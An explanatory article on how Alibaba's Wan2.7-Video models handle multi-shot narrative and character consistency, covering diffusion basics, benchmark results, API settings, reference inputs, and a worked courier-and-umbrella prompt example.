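# Multi-shot and narrative consistency in Alibaba's Wan2.7-Video

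## What Wan2.7-Video is and why stories break at the cut

Wan2.7-Video is a family of four AI models that generate and edit short videos. The Chinese technology company Alibaba released it in April 2026. A user supplies text, images, video or audio and gets back a video of at most 15 seconds. Alibaba markets the models for storytelling, with scenes that keep the same characters and settings from shot to shot and follow the script's order of events.

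A shot is a stretch of video without a cut. A clip is the file that one generation returns, and it may hold one shot or several. Video generators now handle single shots well, and much of the remaining difficulty comes at the cut. *CAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-shot video with sound, scored Wan2.7 and two competitors, Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0, on requests for one to nine shots. All three models' scores fell most between one shot and two.

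### The four models

Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, which developed the models, announced the release on 3 April 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Alibaba Cloud releases Wan2.7-Video video generation model*. Alibaba Cloud's *Wan video editing API reference* (2026), the technical manual for one of the four models, has the same date. Other sources give later dates, such as 7 April from Runpod, a company that rents out computing power.

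Alibaba Cloud's *Video generation and editing models* (2026) sets out how the work divides among the four:

| Model | What the user supplies | Clip length | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| wan2.7-t2v (text-to-video) | Text, with audio if wanted | 2–15 s | Multi-shot narratives with synchronized sound |
| wan2.7-i2v (image-to-video) | An opening image, an opening and a closing image, or a clip to continue | 2–15 s | Animating a still; joining clips into longer videos |
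| wan2.7-r2v (reference-to-video) | Images or videos of what must appear | 2–10 s | Keeping characters the same across scenes |
| wan2.7-videoedit (video editing) | An existing video and written instructions | 2–10 s | Changing the style; replacing elements |

All four models produce 720p or 1080p video at 30 frames per second. Alibaba advertises clips of 2 to 15 seconds for the whole family, but the model it recommends for keeping characters consistent can only generate up to 10 seconds.

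People can use the models on Alibaba's Wan website, in its Qwen app, or through Model Studio, the cloud service where developers call Alibaba's models from their own software. Manila Bulletin's *Alibaba launches Wan2.7-Video and Wan2.7-Image* (2026) noted that the launch material left out prices and regions. Alibaba Cloud's *wan2.7-t2v* page now lists both for the text-to-video model. Alibaba serves it from Beijing, Singapore and Tokyo, and in Beijing charges 0.6 yuan per second of video at 720p and 1 yuan at 1080p, so a full-length 1080p clip costs 15 yuan there. The same page lists two dated versions, from 25 April and 12 June 2026, so tests run in May and July may not have measured the same model. Alibaba opened a successor, Wan3.0, for public testing on 6 August, as 叶 reported in *阿里视频大模型Wan3.0开启公测* (2026).

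### What Alibaba claims

The central claim of Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Wan2.7-Video to Elevate Creators from Executors to Directors*, first published on Alibaba's news site Alizila, is that the suite "addresses critical gaps in narrative coherence and multi-shot consistency". "Addresses" is a cautious word, since a company can address a gap without closing it. Narrative coherence means that events follow the order and logic of the script. Multi-shot consistency, or cross-shot consistency, means that people, places, objects, style and voices stay the same from one shot to the next.

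Alibaba attaches some more definite promises to this. It describes one system that takes text, images, video and audio and carries a user from script input to image control. It promises "cross-video consistency" for up to five distinct characters, each with a voice and a look of their own. And it says that a single prompt can yield a complete storyboard, by which it seems to mean a planned sequence of shots inside the video. (Elsewhere the word usually means a set of still images, one per planned shot, that fixes framing and content before anyone makes the video.)

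Alibaba gives no consistency score for the video models. It does not say how often characters change between shots or compare the models with the previous version, Wan2.6. The article mentions blind tests with human judges, but those tests were of Wan2.7-Image, a separate model for still pictures released a few days earlier, and covered visual fidelity, text rendering and the understanding of concepts.

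Alibaba claims less in its manuals than in its publicity. In *图生视频2.7*, its Chinese guide to the image-to-video model, Alibaba Cloud promises that the subject stays consistent when the shot changes, but does not promise the same for the room, the props or the plot. The phrase "single cohesive system" also describes the model family as a whole. Alibaba Cloud lists only text and audio as inputs for the text-to-video model, and lists reference material, first- and last-frame control (supplying the opening and closing images of a clip) and video extension as unsupported, so a user who needs those has to switch models. Alibaba also does not explain whether "cross-video", in its claim about five characters, refers to shots within one clip or to separately generated clips, which are much harder to keep consistent.

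### Whether the weights are public

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, alter it, and examine how it works. Alibaba released the weights of earlier versions for free. Its Wan team announced the code and weights of Wan2.2 on 28 July 2025 (Wan-Video, *Wan2.2 TI2V 5B*, 2025).

That history may be why some vendors took Wan2.7 to be open as well. Cliprise's *Wan 2.7 Video Suite Is Here* puts all four models under Apache 2.0, a license that allows free commercial use, and PonPon's *WAN 2.7* repeats the claim. Alibaba's own announcement offers only hosted access. The strongest evidence comes from inside the company. *MSAVBench* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper with several co-authors at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, classifies Wan 2.7 as closed-source, as does a later benchmark, *MultiRef-Compass* (2026).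 In August Runpod reported that the newest Wan version with downloadable weights was still Wan2.2. Runpod rents out machines for running open models, so it would have had good reason to advertise open Wan2.7 weights if they existed. The European Open Source AI Index's *Wan* entry also points to Wan2.2.

Alibaba seems never to have published the weights of Wan2.7-Video, though it still releases some specialized models openly, such as Wan-Video's *Wan-Dancer-14B*, which turns music into dance videos. Atlas Cloud, a vendor of access to AI models, noted that Alibaba released an open character-animation model one day after the public test of Wan3.0 began, while keeping Wan3.0's weights closed. Atlas Cloud thinks the flagship generators now earn the money while the side models support the ecosystem. Anyone who wants to judge Wan2.7's consistency can therefore study the output of Alibaba's service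 but cannot inspect the model to see why a character changed.

### How a clip comes out of noise

Most current video generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into video step by step. *MultiShotMaster* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) describes a small research system that adapts the usual method to videos with several shots. Some of the researchers work on Kling, a video generator from Kuaishou that competes with Wan.

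The recipe begins with compression. One network shrinks the frames of a video into a much smaller block of numbers, and the rest of the work happens on that block. For training, the researchers take the block $z_0$ of a real video, draw random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix the two:

$$z_\tau = (1-\tau)\,z_0 + \tau\,\epsilon$$

The mixture is the clean video at $\tau = 0$ and pure noise at $\tau = 1$. The network receives the mixture, $\tau$ and a text description, and is trained to predict $\epsilon - z_0$, the direction from the clean video to the noise. To generate a video, the program starts from fresh noise. At each step the network estimates this direction, and the program moves the block a little in the opposite direction, toward a clean video. Wang and colleagues use 50 steps, after which a decoder expands the block into frames.

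Consistency within a shot comes largely from an operation called attention. The network divides the block into small patches, and attention updates each patch with a weighted mixture of information from the others, including patches from other moments in the video. A coat sleeve in the first second and the same sleeve in the third tend to match because they form together over the same 50 steps, with information passing between them at each step.

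Suppose the user then wants a second shot of the same woman in the same coat and generates it separately. The second run starts from new noise, and no attention connects it to the first. The two runs share only the wording the user repeats. "A woman in a green coat in a kitchen" fits many women, coats and kitchens, and each run generates the unspecified details independently.

As a crude calculation, suppose the prompt leaves ten visible details open, each has two equally likely versions, and the model fills them in independently. Two shots would then agree on all ten about once in a thousand attempts ($1/2^{10}$). Real details are correlated and models favor typical faces and rooms, so the number is only illustrative. A longer prompt would leave fewer details open, but no paragraph can describe a face precisely enough to single it out. *FilmWeaver* (Luo, Li and colleagues), another paper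 with co-authors on the Kling team, also argues that text is too coarse to keep separately generated shots consistent.

### Letting the shots share information

One way around this is for a user or a program to generate a matching set of still images, one for each shot, and then animate each still with an image-to-video model. *Mise-en-Video* (2026) objects that this guarantees consistency only across the opening frames. If the stills show a man from the front and he turns around, the model has to generate the back of his jacket in each shot without reference to the others. Wang and colleagues add that a few stills cannot cover characters who appear only briefly, or scenery outside the frame.

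The alternative is full multi-shot generation, which produces several shots and the cuts between them in one run. *MultiShotMaster* places the compressed shots end to end in one long sequence and applies attention across all of them, so the model can match the coat in shot three to the coat in shot one while both are still half noise. The prompt combines a general caption, which describes the people and the setting for the whole video, with a caption for each shot that covers action, background and camera.

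Joining the shots creates another problem, because attention gives more weight to patches that are close together in space and time. If the frames are numbered continuously across shots, the last frame of one shot looks like the immediate neighbor of the first frame of the next, and the network tends to smooth over the cut. Wang and colleagues add a jump to the numbering at each cut, so that frame $t$ of shot $i$ has position $t + i\varphi$, with $\varphi$ set to 0.5. This marks each boundary while keeping the frames in order.

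The supplement to *MultiShotMaster* reports an experiment that removed the jump. Cut placement error rose from 1.72 to 4.68, and narrative coherence, as scored by Google's Gemini 2.5 model, fell from 0.695 to 0.645. But scene consistency rose slightly, from 0.447 to 0.455, because the videos had hardly any real cuts and almost nothing changed between one "shot" and the next. **A video can score well on consistency by failing to cut at all**, so a consistency score can mislead on its own.

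This experiment allowed attention between shots in both conditions, so it is evidence that the boundary marks help, but it doesn't show how much that attention contributes. Researchers broadly agree that generating shots jointly improves consistency, but *Mise-en-Video* and Luo and colleagues base this claim on surveys of earlier work, without an experiment that isolates the cause.

Joint generation keeps each shot short because all the shots share one sequence of limited length. *MultiShotMaster* fits one to five shots into 5 to 20 seconds. Luo and colleagues propose a memory instead. Their system generates the shots in order, and before each new one it selects the frames from earlier shots that best match the new prompt and uses them as guidance. This allows any number of shots, but during training the network came to rely on the stored frames so heavily that it copied them, producing less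 motion and following the prompt less closely. The researchers countered this by adding noise to the stored frames and mixing in irrelevant ones.

### What Alibaba has disclosed about the design

In its announcement, Alibaba Cloud gives only two hints about how Wan2.7-Video was built. It says the model was "trained on aligned video edits" and uses a "novel end-to-end architecture". Alibaba ties "end-to-end" to reconstructing content from written instructions and reference images, which sounds more like editing than generating shots jointly, though researchers use the term for that too.

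Alibaba has disclosed far more about its image model. *Wan-Image* (2026), a technical report dated 27 April, describes a language model that plans the picture, a diffusion model that renders it, the training data and the human evaluations. No comparable report on the video models appears to exist. Alibaba has not disclosed their size, what footage they were trained on, whether the four share one network, how they turn a request for three shots into three shots, or whether they use diffusion. PonPon's page lists 27 billion parameters and a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which different parts of a network handle different inputs. *Mixture of Video Experts* documents such a design for Wan2.2, and PonPon may have carried over the description from that model.

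Like *MultiShotMaster*, Wan2.7 turns one request into several shots, but its output doesn't show whether it uses the same method. It could instead plan the shots, generate them one at a time and join them before returning the file, and the result would look the same. The argument about drift holds either way, because it applies to any generator that fills in open details at random and makes shots in separate runs, as happens with Wan2.7 whenever a story is too long for one clip.

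### Five things that can break

A multi-shot video can be inconsistent in several ways, and fixing one may not help with another. For example, a three-shot scene might open with a woman in a green coat sitting in a kitchen, with the window on her left and a full glass in front of her. She says that she is done waiting. She drinks the whole glass and walks out.

Her appearance is inconsistent if the coat is green in the first shot and blue in the second, or if a different woman is wearing it. Viewers notice this failure first, and reference images address it most directly.

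Place and layout break if the window jumps to her right while she and the camera stay where they were, even if the rest of the kitchen looks the same. Wei and colleagues score the spatial layout across shots separately from the look of the background. This is useful because a model can reproduce the right tiles and cupboards but put them on the wrong side of the room.

The state of an object breaks if a character drains a glass and it is full again after the cut. The glass has to change once and then stay changed, rather than look the same in every shot, so a reference picture of the full glass would make this error more likely. Wei and colleagues list no cross-shot measure devoted to object state.

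A character's voice is inconsistent if she sounds low and hoarse in one shot and bright in the next. The coherence check in the *MultiShotMaster* supplement would miss this change because it gives Gemini 20 still frames from each video, which have no sound. Wei and colleagues do measure whether each speaker's timbre stays stable from shot to shot.

The order of events breaks if she walks out before she drinks, or gets up from the table in one shot and again in the next. The supplement has a smaller example, in which a raised hand is back at its starting position after the cut. These errors can occur even when the woman, the kitchen, the glass and the voice all match.

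## Turning a script into several shots with one prompt

With Wan2.7's text-to-video model, the user asks for several shots in the prompt itself, either with an instruction such as "Generate a multi-shot video" or by describing the shots one after another. The previous version, Wan2.6, had a separate setting for this called shot_type. Wan2.7 has no such setting, and sending it shot_type has no effect, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Wan2.7-T2V API Reference*.

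Resellers' pages don't all match this. Runware's *Wan2.7* still lists a shot-type setting, with "single" as the default. But Runware's sample request leaves that setting at its default while its prompt specifies several cuts across five 3-second blocks, which suggests the setting has no effect. Vercel's *Wan v2.7 Text-to-Video* mentions only control through the prompt.

### Writing and sending the request

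The formula in Alibaba Cloud's *Video generation prompt guide* begins with an overall description of the video's theme, style and main event. Each shot then gets a number, a timestamp and a description of what happens in it. In Alibaba's example, a boy sits alone in a playground with a letter, a "hard cut transition" leads to a close-up of his eyes, and another leads to a classroom where a girl comforts him. The example's timestamps leave gaps between shots (0–3, 4–6 and 7–10 seconds). The API reference uses timestamps without gaps (0–3, 3–6), which seem safer to copy.

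Timestamps are optional. Alibaba Cloud's text-to-video guide also includes prompts that only number the shots and others that tell the story in ordinary prose. But its sample videos now come from Wan3.0, so they don't show how Wan2.7 handles prompts without timestamps.

In order, a developer does the following:

1. Write the prompt in Chinese or English. The limit is 5,000 characters, and each letter or Chinese character counts as one. Alibaba automatically cuts off anything beyond that, so an overlong script would probably lose its last shots.
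2. List anything that must stay out of the video in a separate negative prompt of up to 500 characters.
3. Set the duration to match the timestamps. The default is 5 seconds, so a 15-second script sent without this setting produces a 5-second clip.
4. Choose the resolution and the aspect ratio. The default is 1080p, but 720p is cheaper for trial runs.
5. Leave automatic prompt rewriting on, which is the default, or turn it off.
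6. Supply an audio file, or describe the sound in the prompt.
7. Choose a seed, a number that fixes the random starting point of the generation.
8. Send the request and check for the result every 15 seconds or so. A clip usually takes one to five minutes, and Alibaba deletes it after 24 hours.

The audio file can be a WAV or MP3 of 2 to 30 seconds and at most 15 MB. If it is longer than the video, Alibaba discards the excess, and if it is shorter, the rest of the video is silent. The model matches mouth movements to the recording. One recording runs under the whole clip, so a user can place each line at the second where it belongs, though Alibaba doesn't promise that the cuts will line up with it. Without a file, the model adds its own music, effects or voices. Alibaba's guide recommends describing a voice by its line, emotion, tone, speed, timbre and accent. (Holding one voice steady from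 clip to clip takes a reference recording.)

A fixed seed makes results more repeatable, but Alibaba Cloud warns that the same seed may not give the same video twice. Alibaba's list of response fields doesn't include the seed, so a user who leaves it blank may have no way to recover it after a good result. It is better to pick a number in advance. Keeping that number while changing one phrase in the prompt makes the effect of the phrase easier to see.

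### Whether to let Alibaba rewrite the prompt

When prompt rewriting is on, a language model rewrites the prompt before generation. Alibaba says this greatly improves results from short prompts but takes extra time. The response includes the user's original prompt but apparently not the rewritten one, so someone who asks for five shots and gets six can't tell whether the rewriting or the video model added the sixth.

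Sources disagree on when to turn off prompt rewriting. Magnific's *Alibaba WAN 2.7 integration*, a reseller's guide, recommends rewriting for short prompts and advises against it for precise control. Runware warns that it affects reproducibility. Qianwen, another platform that documents the model, recommends rewriting for multi-shot videos because it improves the shot descriptions. Alibaba leaves it on in its own five-shot sample, a detective story. Wan2.6 required it for multi-shot generation.

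No one seems to have published a test that settles whether prompt rewriting should be on or off. For a script that already describes every shot, off looks like the better starting point, because rewriting has little to add and may alter wording the user chose on purpose. For a short idea, Alibaba Cloud suggests giving its prompt formulas to a language model such as qwen3.6-plus and asking it to expand the idea. The user can then read and correct the expanded prompt before sending it with rewriting off.

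### Letting the model plan the shots

In its launch announcement, Alibaba Cloud says Wan2.7-Video turns simple inputs into "dramatic, interlocking storylines through intelligent scheduling", but it doesn't define "intelligent scheduling". The manuals describe two mechanisms that could be behind it. If a prompt gives no shot structure, the model produces one shot or several depending on the prompt's meaning. The rewriting step can also expand a single sentence into a detailed description. Alibaba may mean these two together, or a separate planning component that it hasn't documented.

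Researchers have built shot planners as separate programs. *From Synopsis to Storyboard*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, presents QwenCine, a language model trained to turn a simple synopsis into a structured, storyboard-level prompt. The rationale is that professionals specify things like framing, characters and layout, while amateurs write vague descriptions and get incoherent videos. If that is right, automatic planning could improve consistency as well as save effort, because a planner can repeat details such as a character's green coat in the description of every shot.

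In exchange, a user who writes a one-sentence prompt lets the system decide the number of shots, the cut times, the framing and the dialogue, and sees the plan only as a finished video. This works well for someone who is still looking for ideas but poorly for a fixed script, because the system may drop or reorder an event that the story depends on.

Writing out every shot lets the user specify all of this, but the model may not follow the script. The timestamps are only words in the prompt. *MSBench* (Huang, Liang et al., 2026) tested 14 systems, including Wan2.6 but not Wan2.7, on scripts that gave the time span, camera work and transition for each shot. Wan2.6 scored 61.8 out of 100 for how closely its cuts followed the script. MultiShotMaster, the research system described earlier, receives the length of each shot as a separate input and scored 87.0. Kling 3.0 scored 82.4 without separate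 inputs, so a model can follow written times fairly well, and Wan2.7 may do better than Wan2.6.

Both approaches return one finished file. *STAGE* (2025), a paper on storyboard-based generation, criticizes this method as "all-or-nothing", because one bad shot can mean running the whole clip again. If each of five shots had an independent 80% chance of being acceptable, all five would succeed in about a third of runs ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). The user would need about three runs on average to get one good clip, which would cost about 27 yuan at Alibaba's Beijing price for 720p.

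### How much speech fits in a shot

In a 15-second clip, five equal shots last 3 seconds each, and nine last about 1.7 seconds each. English speakers in conversation say roughly 150 words a minute, or 2.5 words a second, so a 3-second shot holds about seven words if the speaker talks from one cut to the next, though five words fit more comfortably. A 1.7-second shot holds about four words with no pause.

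In the videos inspected for *CAST-Bench*, generators cut off the ends of lines that were too long instead of speeding up the speech, and padded short lines with unrequested speech. Wan2.7 scored 0.749 for speaking the requested words on single-shot prompts and 0.343 on multi-shot prompts. The clips were about 10 seconds long and the multi-shot prompts asked for 4.5 shots on average, which leaves about 2.2 seconds per shot. Lack of time may explain part of the drop, but the benchmark doesn't separate it from the effect of the cuts between shots.

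Shots can differ in length. In one of Alibaba's examples, the four shots last 2, 2, 3 and 3 seconds. If a scene depends on a ten-word line, the shot with that line could last 5 seconds, with the extra time taken from shots without dialogue.

### An example: the courier and the umbrella

The following example prompt has not been tested. A courier brings a red umbrella into a shop, and the umbrella breaks in shot 3.

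> Generate a multi-shot video in five shots. The video is a gentle comedy about a delivery that goes wrong, in a realistic style with soft gray daylight. The courier is a woman of about thirty with short black hair, a yellow rain jacket and a black shoulder bag. The shopkeeper is a man of about sixty with a white beard and a dark green apron. The hat shop is small, with the door on the left and a wooden counter on the right. No background music.
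>
> Shot 1 [0–3 s] Wide shot, fixed camera. On a rainy street, the courier in the yellow rain jacket walks up to the hat shop carrying a closed, undamaged red umbrella with a curved wooden handle. Nobody speaks.
>
> Shot 2 [3–6 s] Hard cut transition. Medium shot inside the hat shop, door on the left, counter on the right. The courier in the yellow rain jacket stands at the counter and holds up the closed, undamaged red umbrella with a curved wooden handle. She says brightly, in a clear voice: "One red umbrella."
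>
> Shot 3 [6–9 s] Hard cut transition. Close-up at the counter of the hat shop. The courier in the yellow rain jacket opens the red umbrella with a curved wooden handle, and two metal ribs snap with a sharp metallic crack and poke through the red cloth. Nobody speaks.
>
> Shot 4 [9–12 s] Hard cut transition. Medium shot inside the hat shop, door on the left, counter on the right. The courier in the yellow rain jacket stares at the open red umbrella with a curved wooden handle and two broken ribs poking through the cloth. She says quietly, in the same clear voice: "It was fine outside."
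>
> Shot 5 [12–15 s] Hard cut transition. Wide shot of the hat shop, door on the left, counter on the right. The shopkeeper in the dark green apron slides a roll of tape across the counter. The courier in the yellow rain jacket still holds the open red umbrella with a curved wooden handle and two broken ribs poking through the cloth. Nobody speaks.

The prompt uses less than half of the 5,000 characters. The request would set the duration to 15 seconds, fix a seed and turn rewriting off. Much of the text is repetition:

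| Detail | Where it appears | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Courier's yellow rain jacket | Every shot | Ties "the courier" to one look |
| Umbrella's color and handle | Every shot | Marks it as the same umbrella |
| Umbrella's condition | Closed and undamaged in shots 1 and 2; snaps in shot 3; open with two broken ribs in shots 4 and 5 | It has to change once and stay changed |
| Door on the left, counter on the right | Shots 2, 4 and 5 | The room could flip at a cut |
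| Each spoken line | Once | A repeated line could be heard twice |

The umbrella's condition is the most important detail. If shot 4 mentioned only "the red umbrella", the model would have to carry the damage over from shot 3, and an intact umbrella would still match the prompt. The opening description leaves out the umbrella because "an umbrella that breaks" might produce a broken one in shot 1. Putting "broken umbrella" in the negative prompt would work against shots 3 to 5, because the negative prompt applies to the whole clip.

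Alibaba's own examples repeat less. The detective wears a black trench coat in shot 1 and "his coat" in shot 2, in line with Alibaba's promise that the model keeps key elements consistent. The scripts that Huang and colleagues wrote reuse a fixed label for each person and place, which reduces ambiguity. Neither the examples nor the scripts test whether repetition helps Wan2.7, but its only drawback is a longer prompt. Repetition can't specify the courier's exact face, because that requires a reference image.

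### When the shots come out wrong

Missing cuts are a particular risk when neighboring shots share a location. In *MSBench*, six of the 14 systems produced a smaller share of the requested cuts, by 13 to 47 percentage points, when the whole script stayed in one place. Huang and colleagues rewrote 24 such scripts so that the second shot moved somewhere new, and ran both versions on Wan2.6, Wan2.2 and Kling 2.6. The move added a shot boundary in 32 of the 72 pairs of videos and removed a boundary in 3. It is only a partial remedy, because most of the added boundaries were not the hard cut that the script asked for.

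Four of the courier's five shots are in the hat shop. If two of them merge into one, the user could move shot 4 to the street and rewrite her line to fit. If the story has to stay indoors, it's worth trying to change the framing more between the shots, though no published test supports this.

For a single continuous take, the documented way to prevent unrequested cuts is to write "Generate single shot." in the prompt. Extra shots in a multi-shot video are harder to prevent. Huang and colleagues found that systems built for multi-shot generation added shots more often as scripts got longer, so the best-supported fix is to ask for fewer shots. Wan2.7 scored 0.894 on *CAST-Bench* for matching the requested number of shots, so wrong counts are probably uncommon.

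Actions can also merge or crowd each other out. In *CAST-Bench*, generators put the shots of fast action scenes in a chaotic order or failed to divide the scenes into shots at all. When a prompt asked two people to speak at once, the generators usually made them take turns, dropped a line or had both faces mouth the same words. It therefore makes sense to limit each shot to one main action and one speaker, though the benchmark didn't test whether this helps. Shot 3 of the courier scene contains two events, the umbrella opening and the snap. If they blurred together, the prompt could start the shot with the umbrella half open.

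Some instructions are less likely to work than others. Across all the systems in *MSBench*, a requested dissolve, in which one shot fades into the next, came out as a hard cut 45.9% of the time and as a dissolve 28.5% of the time. A user who wants a dissolve may get better results by generating a hard cut and adding the effect in editing software. Among camera instructions, eye-level views scored 76.0 out of 100 and static cameras 73.6, while tracking shots scored 26.6 and tilted angles 14.3.

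## Holding characters, voices and places steady with references

To fix the courier's face, the user needs the reference-to-video model, wan2.7-r2v. Alibaba Cloud's *万相2.7-参考生视频API参考*, the Chinese technical manual for this model, sets these limits:

| Input | How many | Limits | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference image | Up to 5, counting reference videos | JPEG, PNG, BMP or WEBP, up to 20 MB | The look of a person, animal, object or place |
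| Reference video | Up to 5, counting reference images | MP4 or MOV, 1–30 s, up to 100 MB | The look of a person, animal or object, and a voice if there is sound |
| Voice recording | One per reference image or video | WAV or MP3, 1–10 s, up to 15 MB | The timbre of that character's voice |
| First frame | One, on top of the five references | A still image | The opening composition |

### Sending the references

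A developer takes these steps:

1. Choose at least one reference image or video. Each may show only one character.
2. Put the files in order. Images and videos have separate numbering, so the first image is "Image 1" and the first video is "Video 1", whichever comes first in the list.
3. Attach each voice recording to the image or video of the character who should have that voice.
4. Write the prompt with these labels. English prompts need the capital letter and the space. If there is only one reference, "reference image" or "reference video" is enough, and the first frame usually needs no mention.
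5. Set the duration, which is again 5 seconds by default, and send the request.

The numbering is easy to get wrong. In the opening example of Alibaba Cloud's English user guide, *Reference-to-video*, a musician holds the object in Image 2, but in the sample code below it he holds the one in Image 3, although the files appear to be the same.

The maximum length is probably **10 seconds if the references include a video and 15 seconds if they don't**. This rule comes from the Chinese manual, which is the most specific source, and it would explain why other sources disagree. The resellers Artlist and Magnific give 10 seconds, as does Alibaba's own overview of its video models, while Runware lists 2 to 15 seconds for Wan2.7 as a whole. Alibaba's sample requests don't confirm the 15-second limit, since they all ask for 10 seconds, even those without a video. Resellers can also set lower limits.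 Alibaba doesn't charge for a 15-second request that fails.

Reference images are free, but Alibaba bills for up to 5 seconds of reference video on top of the output, so a 10-second clip guided by one 5-second video costs as much as 15 seconds of output. Alibaba accepts longer reference videos but doesn't say whether the model uses the unbilled part, so it's safest to put the clearest view of the character at the start.

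### Five characters in practice

The five-character claim in Alibaba Cloud's launch announcement is broader than the limit on its product page, *wan2.7-r2v*, which lists up to five image or video inputs. Characters, props and places share these five inputs. If five people each take one, no reference is left for an umbrella or a shop, although the first frame could show the setting.

Five speakers would also have only about seven words each in a 15-second clip. None of the worked examples in Alibaba's English guide has more than two characters.

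Scenes with five characters were possible before Wan2.7, as a 15 March edition of Alibaba Cloud's guide, *Reference-to-video* (2026), shows. At that time, copying a voice required a reference video. Wan2.7 can instead attach a voice recording to a still image, which also still allows videos of up to 15 seconds.

The manual lists no way to save a character between requests. If "cross-video consistency" covers separately generated clips, it depends on the user sending the same files each time.

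### What a reference leaves open

A reference, like a still used as an opening frame, leaves out details that the model then has to fill in. A front view of the courier doesn't show the back of her jacket, a picture of a closed umbrella doesn't show what it looks like with broken ribs, and portraits of two people don't show which of them should stand on the left.

In *Beyond Copy-Paste*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this gap on seven video models, though not on Wan2.7. In one test, they gave each model three pictures of an object and asked it to show the object from other angles. In the other, they added noise to real product videos, such as one of a backpack being opened, and had the models restore them using product photos. Models that tended to copy their references drifted at unseen angles.

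Such models are usually scored by how closely their output resembles the reference. VACE-14B came first and Phantom-14B last by that measure, but Phantom-14B led when the researchers compared the output with the real views and states. A close match to the reference photo is therefore weak evidence that the back of the jacket will be right. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, tested objects rather than leading characters, so the problem may be larger or smaller for people.

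### Choosing the references

One clear image is enough for a character who always faces the camera. The courier walks up to a shop and may turn her back, so she needs more views. Separate front, side and back photos would use three of the five references, and the model might treat them as three women. Alibaba Cloud says that an image can contain several views, so a single picture can show all three and use only one reference. *MSR* (2026), a paper on generating video from several references, likewise treats such a picture as one input and does not assume that each view is a separate subject.

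Wan2.7 also interprets grids of panels as storyboards, and Alibaba doesn't explain how the model distinguishes a storyboard from a character sheet. A plain background without panel borders probably helps, as does stating in the prompt that all the views show one woman.

Separate images of the two people are better than one photo of both. A single photo would save a reference, but it would break Alibaba's rule of one character per reference and leave only one voice recording for the two of them. *OmniVBench* (2026), a benchmark for reference-to-video generation, treats references with several candidates as a separate kind of task because the model first has to locate the right one.

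Users can set a character's voice with a recording or a description in the prompt, but a recording is worth making for anyone who speaks in more than one clip. The model copies only the timbre and ignores the words. The prompt still has to describe how the character delivers each line, and Alibaba recommends making the recording in the same language as the prompt. If a reference video has sound, the model uses that voice unless the user attaches a separate recording.

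Wan2.7 may not reliably reproduce a voice from a recording. *MultiRef-Compass* found that neither Seedance 2.0 nor Kling 3.0 reliably preserved a supplied voice, but it did not run this test on Wan2.7. The reference-to-video manual also lists no input for a finished soundtrack, so a user who has already recorded the dialogue can supply an actor's timbre but not the performance.

A background image fixes the furniture, colors and position of the door as seen from one side. If the camera turns around, the model has to make up the opposite wall. Alibaba advises against using footage of empty scenery as a reference video, so a still is a better choice. A text description with no reference suits a location that appears only once, such as the courier's street. When the whole clip takes place in one room, the first frame can show both the room and where people stand at the start. The video then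 takes its aspect ratio from that image.

### Using a storyboard as one image

The model also accepts a multi-panel image, a grid with one panel per planned shot. One of Alibaba's examples pairs a nine-panel image with a story about a boy and a flying robot searching a forest for treasure. The prompt describes the style, characters and forest once, then lists nine numbered shots, from a wide view of the trees to the pair in front of a treasure chest. Alibaba Cloud says the prompt only needs to cover the key shots, because the model recognizes the panel layout and fills in the rest.

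According to the launch announcement, such images can "precisely dictate" story direction, camera composition and characters. Alibaba gives no figures for how closely the model follows the panels.

A set of character references shows what people look like, but their place in each shot has to be described in the prompt. A storyboard also shows the framing, the positions and the order of events. *OmniVBench* similarly distinguishes storyboards, which guide a video's structure, from pictures of people, objects and scenes, which supply its content.

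Each face in the storyboard is small, and if the boy's hat differs between two panels, the model receives conflicting instructions. All the characters share one reference, so at most one of them can have a recorded voice. The example fits nine shots into 10 seconds, or about 1.1 seconds each, which suits action better than dialogue.

Combining a storyboard with a portrait of each character would make sense, and the limit of five references seems to allow it, but Alibaba's examples use the storyboard alone. The Chinese manual recommends sending only one multi-panel image at a time, while the English guide presents one as the maximum.

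### The courier scene with references

The courier scene depends on two faces, one voice and an umbrella that changes, so separate references suit it better than a storyboard. It needs all five:

| Label | What the image shows | Where the prompt uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | The courier in her yellow jacket from the front, side and back, with empty hands; voice recording attached | Every shot |
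| Image 2 | The shopkeeper in his green apron | Shot 5 |
| Image 3 | The red umbrella, closed and undamaged | Shots 1 to 3 |
| Image 4 | The same umbrella, open, with two broken ribs | Shots 3 to 5 |
| Image 5 | The empty shop, with the door on the left and the counter on the right | Shots 2 to 5 |

The shopkeeper has no lines, so he needs no recording. To keep the handle and the shade of red the same, the user could make Image 4 by editing Image 3. There is no reference video, so the manual allows the full 15 seconds. The rewritten prompt, also untested, reads:

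> Generate a multi-shot video in five shots. The video is a gentle comedy about a delivery that goes wrong, in a realistic style with soft gray daylight. The courier is the woman in Image 1, wearing a yellow rain jacket. All the views in Image 1 show the same woman. The shopkeeper is the man in Image 2, wearing a dark green apron. The hat shop is the room in Image 5. No background music.
>
> Shot 1 [0–3 s] Wide shot, fixed camera. On a rainy street, the courier in Image 1 walks up to the hat shop carrying the closed, undamaged red umbrella in Image 3. Nobody speaks.
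>
> Shot 2 [3–6 s] Hard cut transition. Medium shot inside the hat shop in Image 5, door on the left, counter on the right. The courier in Image 1 stands at the counter and holds up the closed, undamaged red umbrella in Image 3. The courier in Image 1 says brightly: "One red umbrella."
>
> Shot 3 [6–9 s] Hard cut transition. Close-up at the counter of the hat shop in Image 5. The courier in Image 1 opens the red umbrella in Image 3. Two metal ribs snap with a sharp crack, and the same umbrella now looks as it does in Image 4. Nobody speaks.
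>
> Shot 4 [9–12 s] Hard cut transition. Medium shot inside the hat shop in Image 5, door on the left, counter on the right. The courier in Image 1 stares at the broken red umbrella in Image 4. The courier in Image 1 says quietly: "It was fine outside."
>
> Shot 5 [12–15 s] Hard cut transition. Wide shot of the hat shop in Image 5, door on the left, counter on the right. The shopkeeper in Image 2 stands behind the counter and slides a roll of tape across it. The courier in Image 1 stands in front of the counter, still holding the broken red umbrella in Image 4. Nobody speaks.

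Alibaba Cloud accepts either a bare label ("Image 1") or a label with a description ("the cat in Image 1"). The prompt uses descriptions because they make a numbering mistake easier to notice and may help the model tell the two people apart. It also names the speaker of each spoken line in full, since "she" would give the model less to match with the recording.

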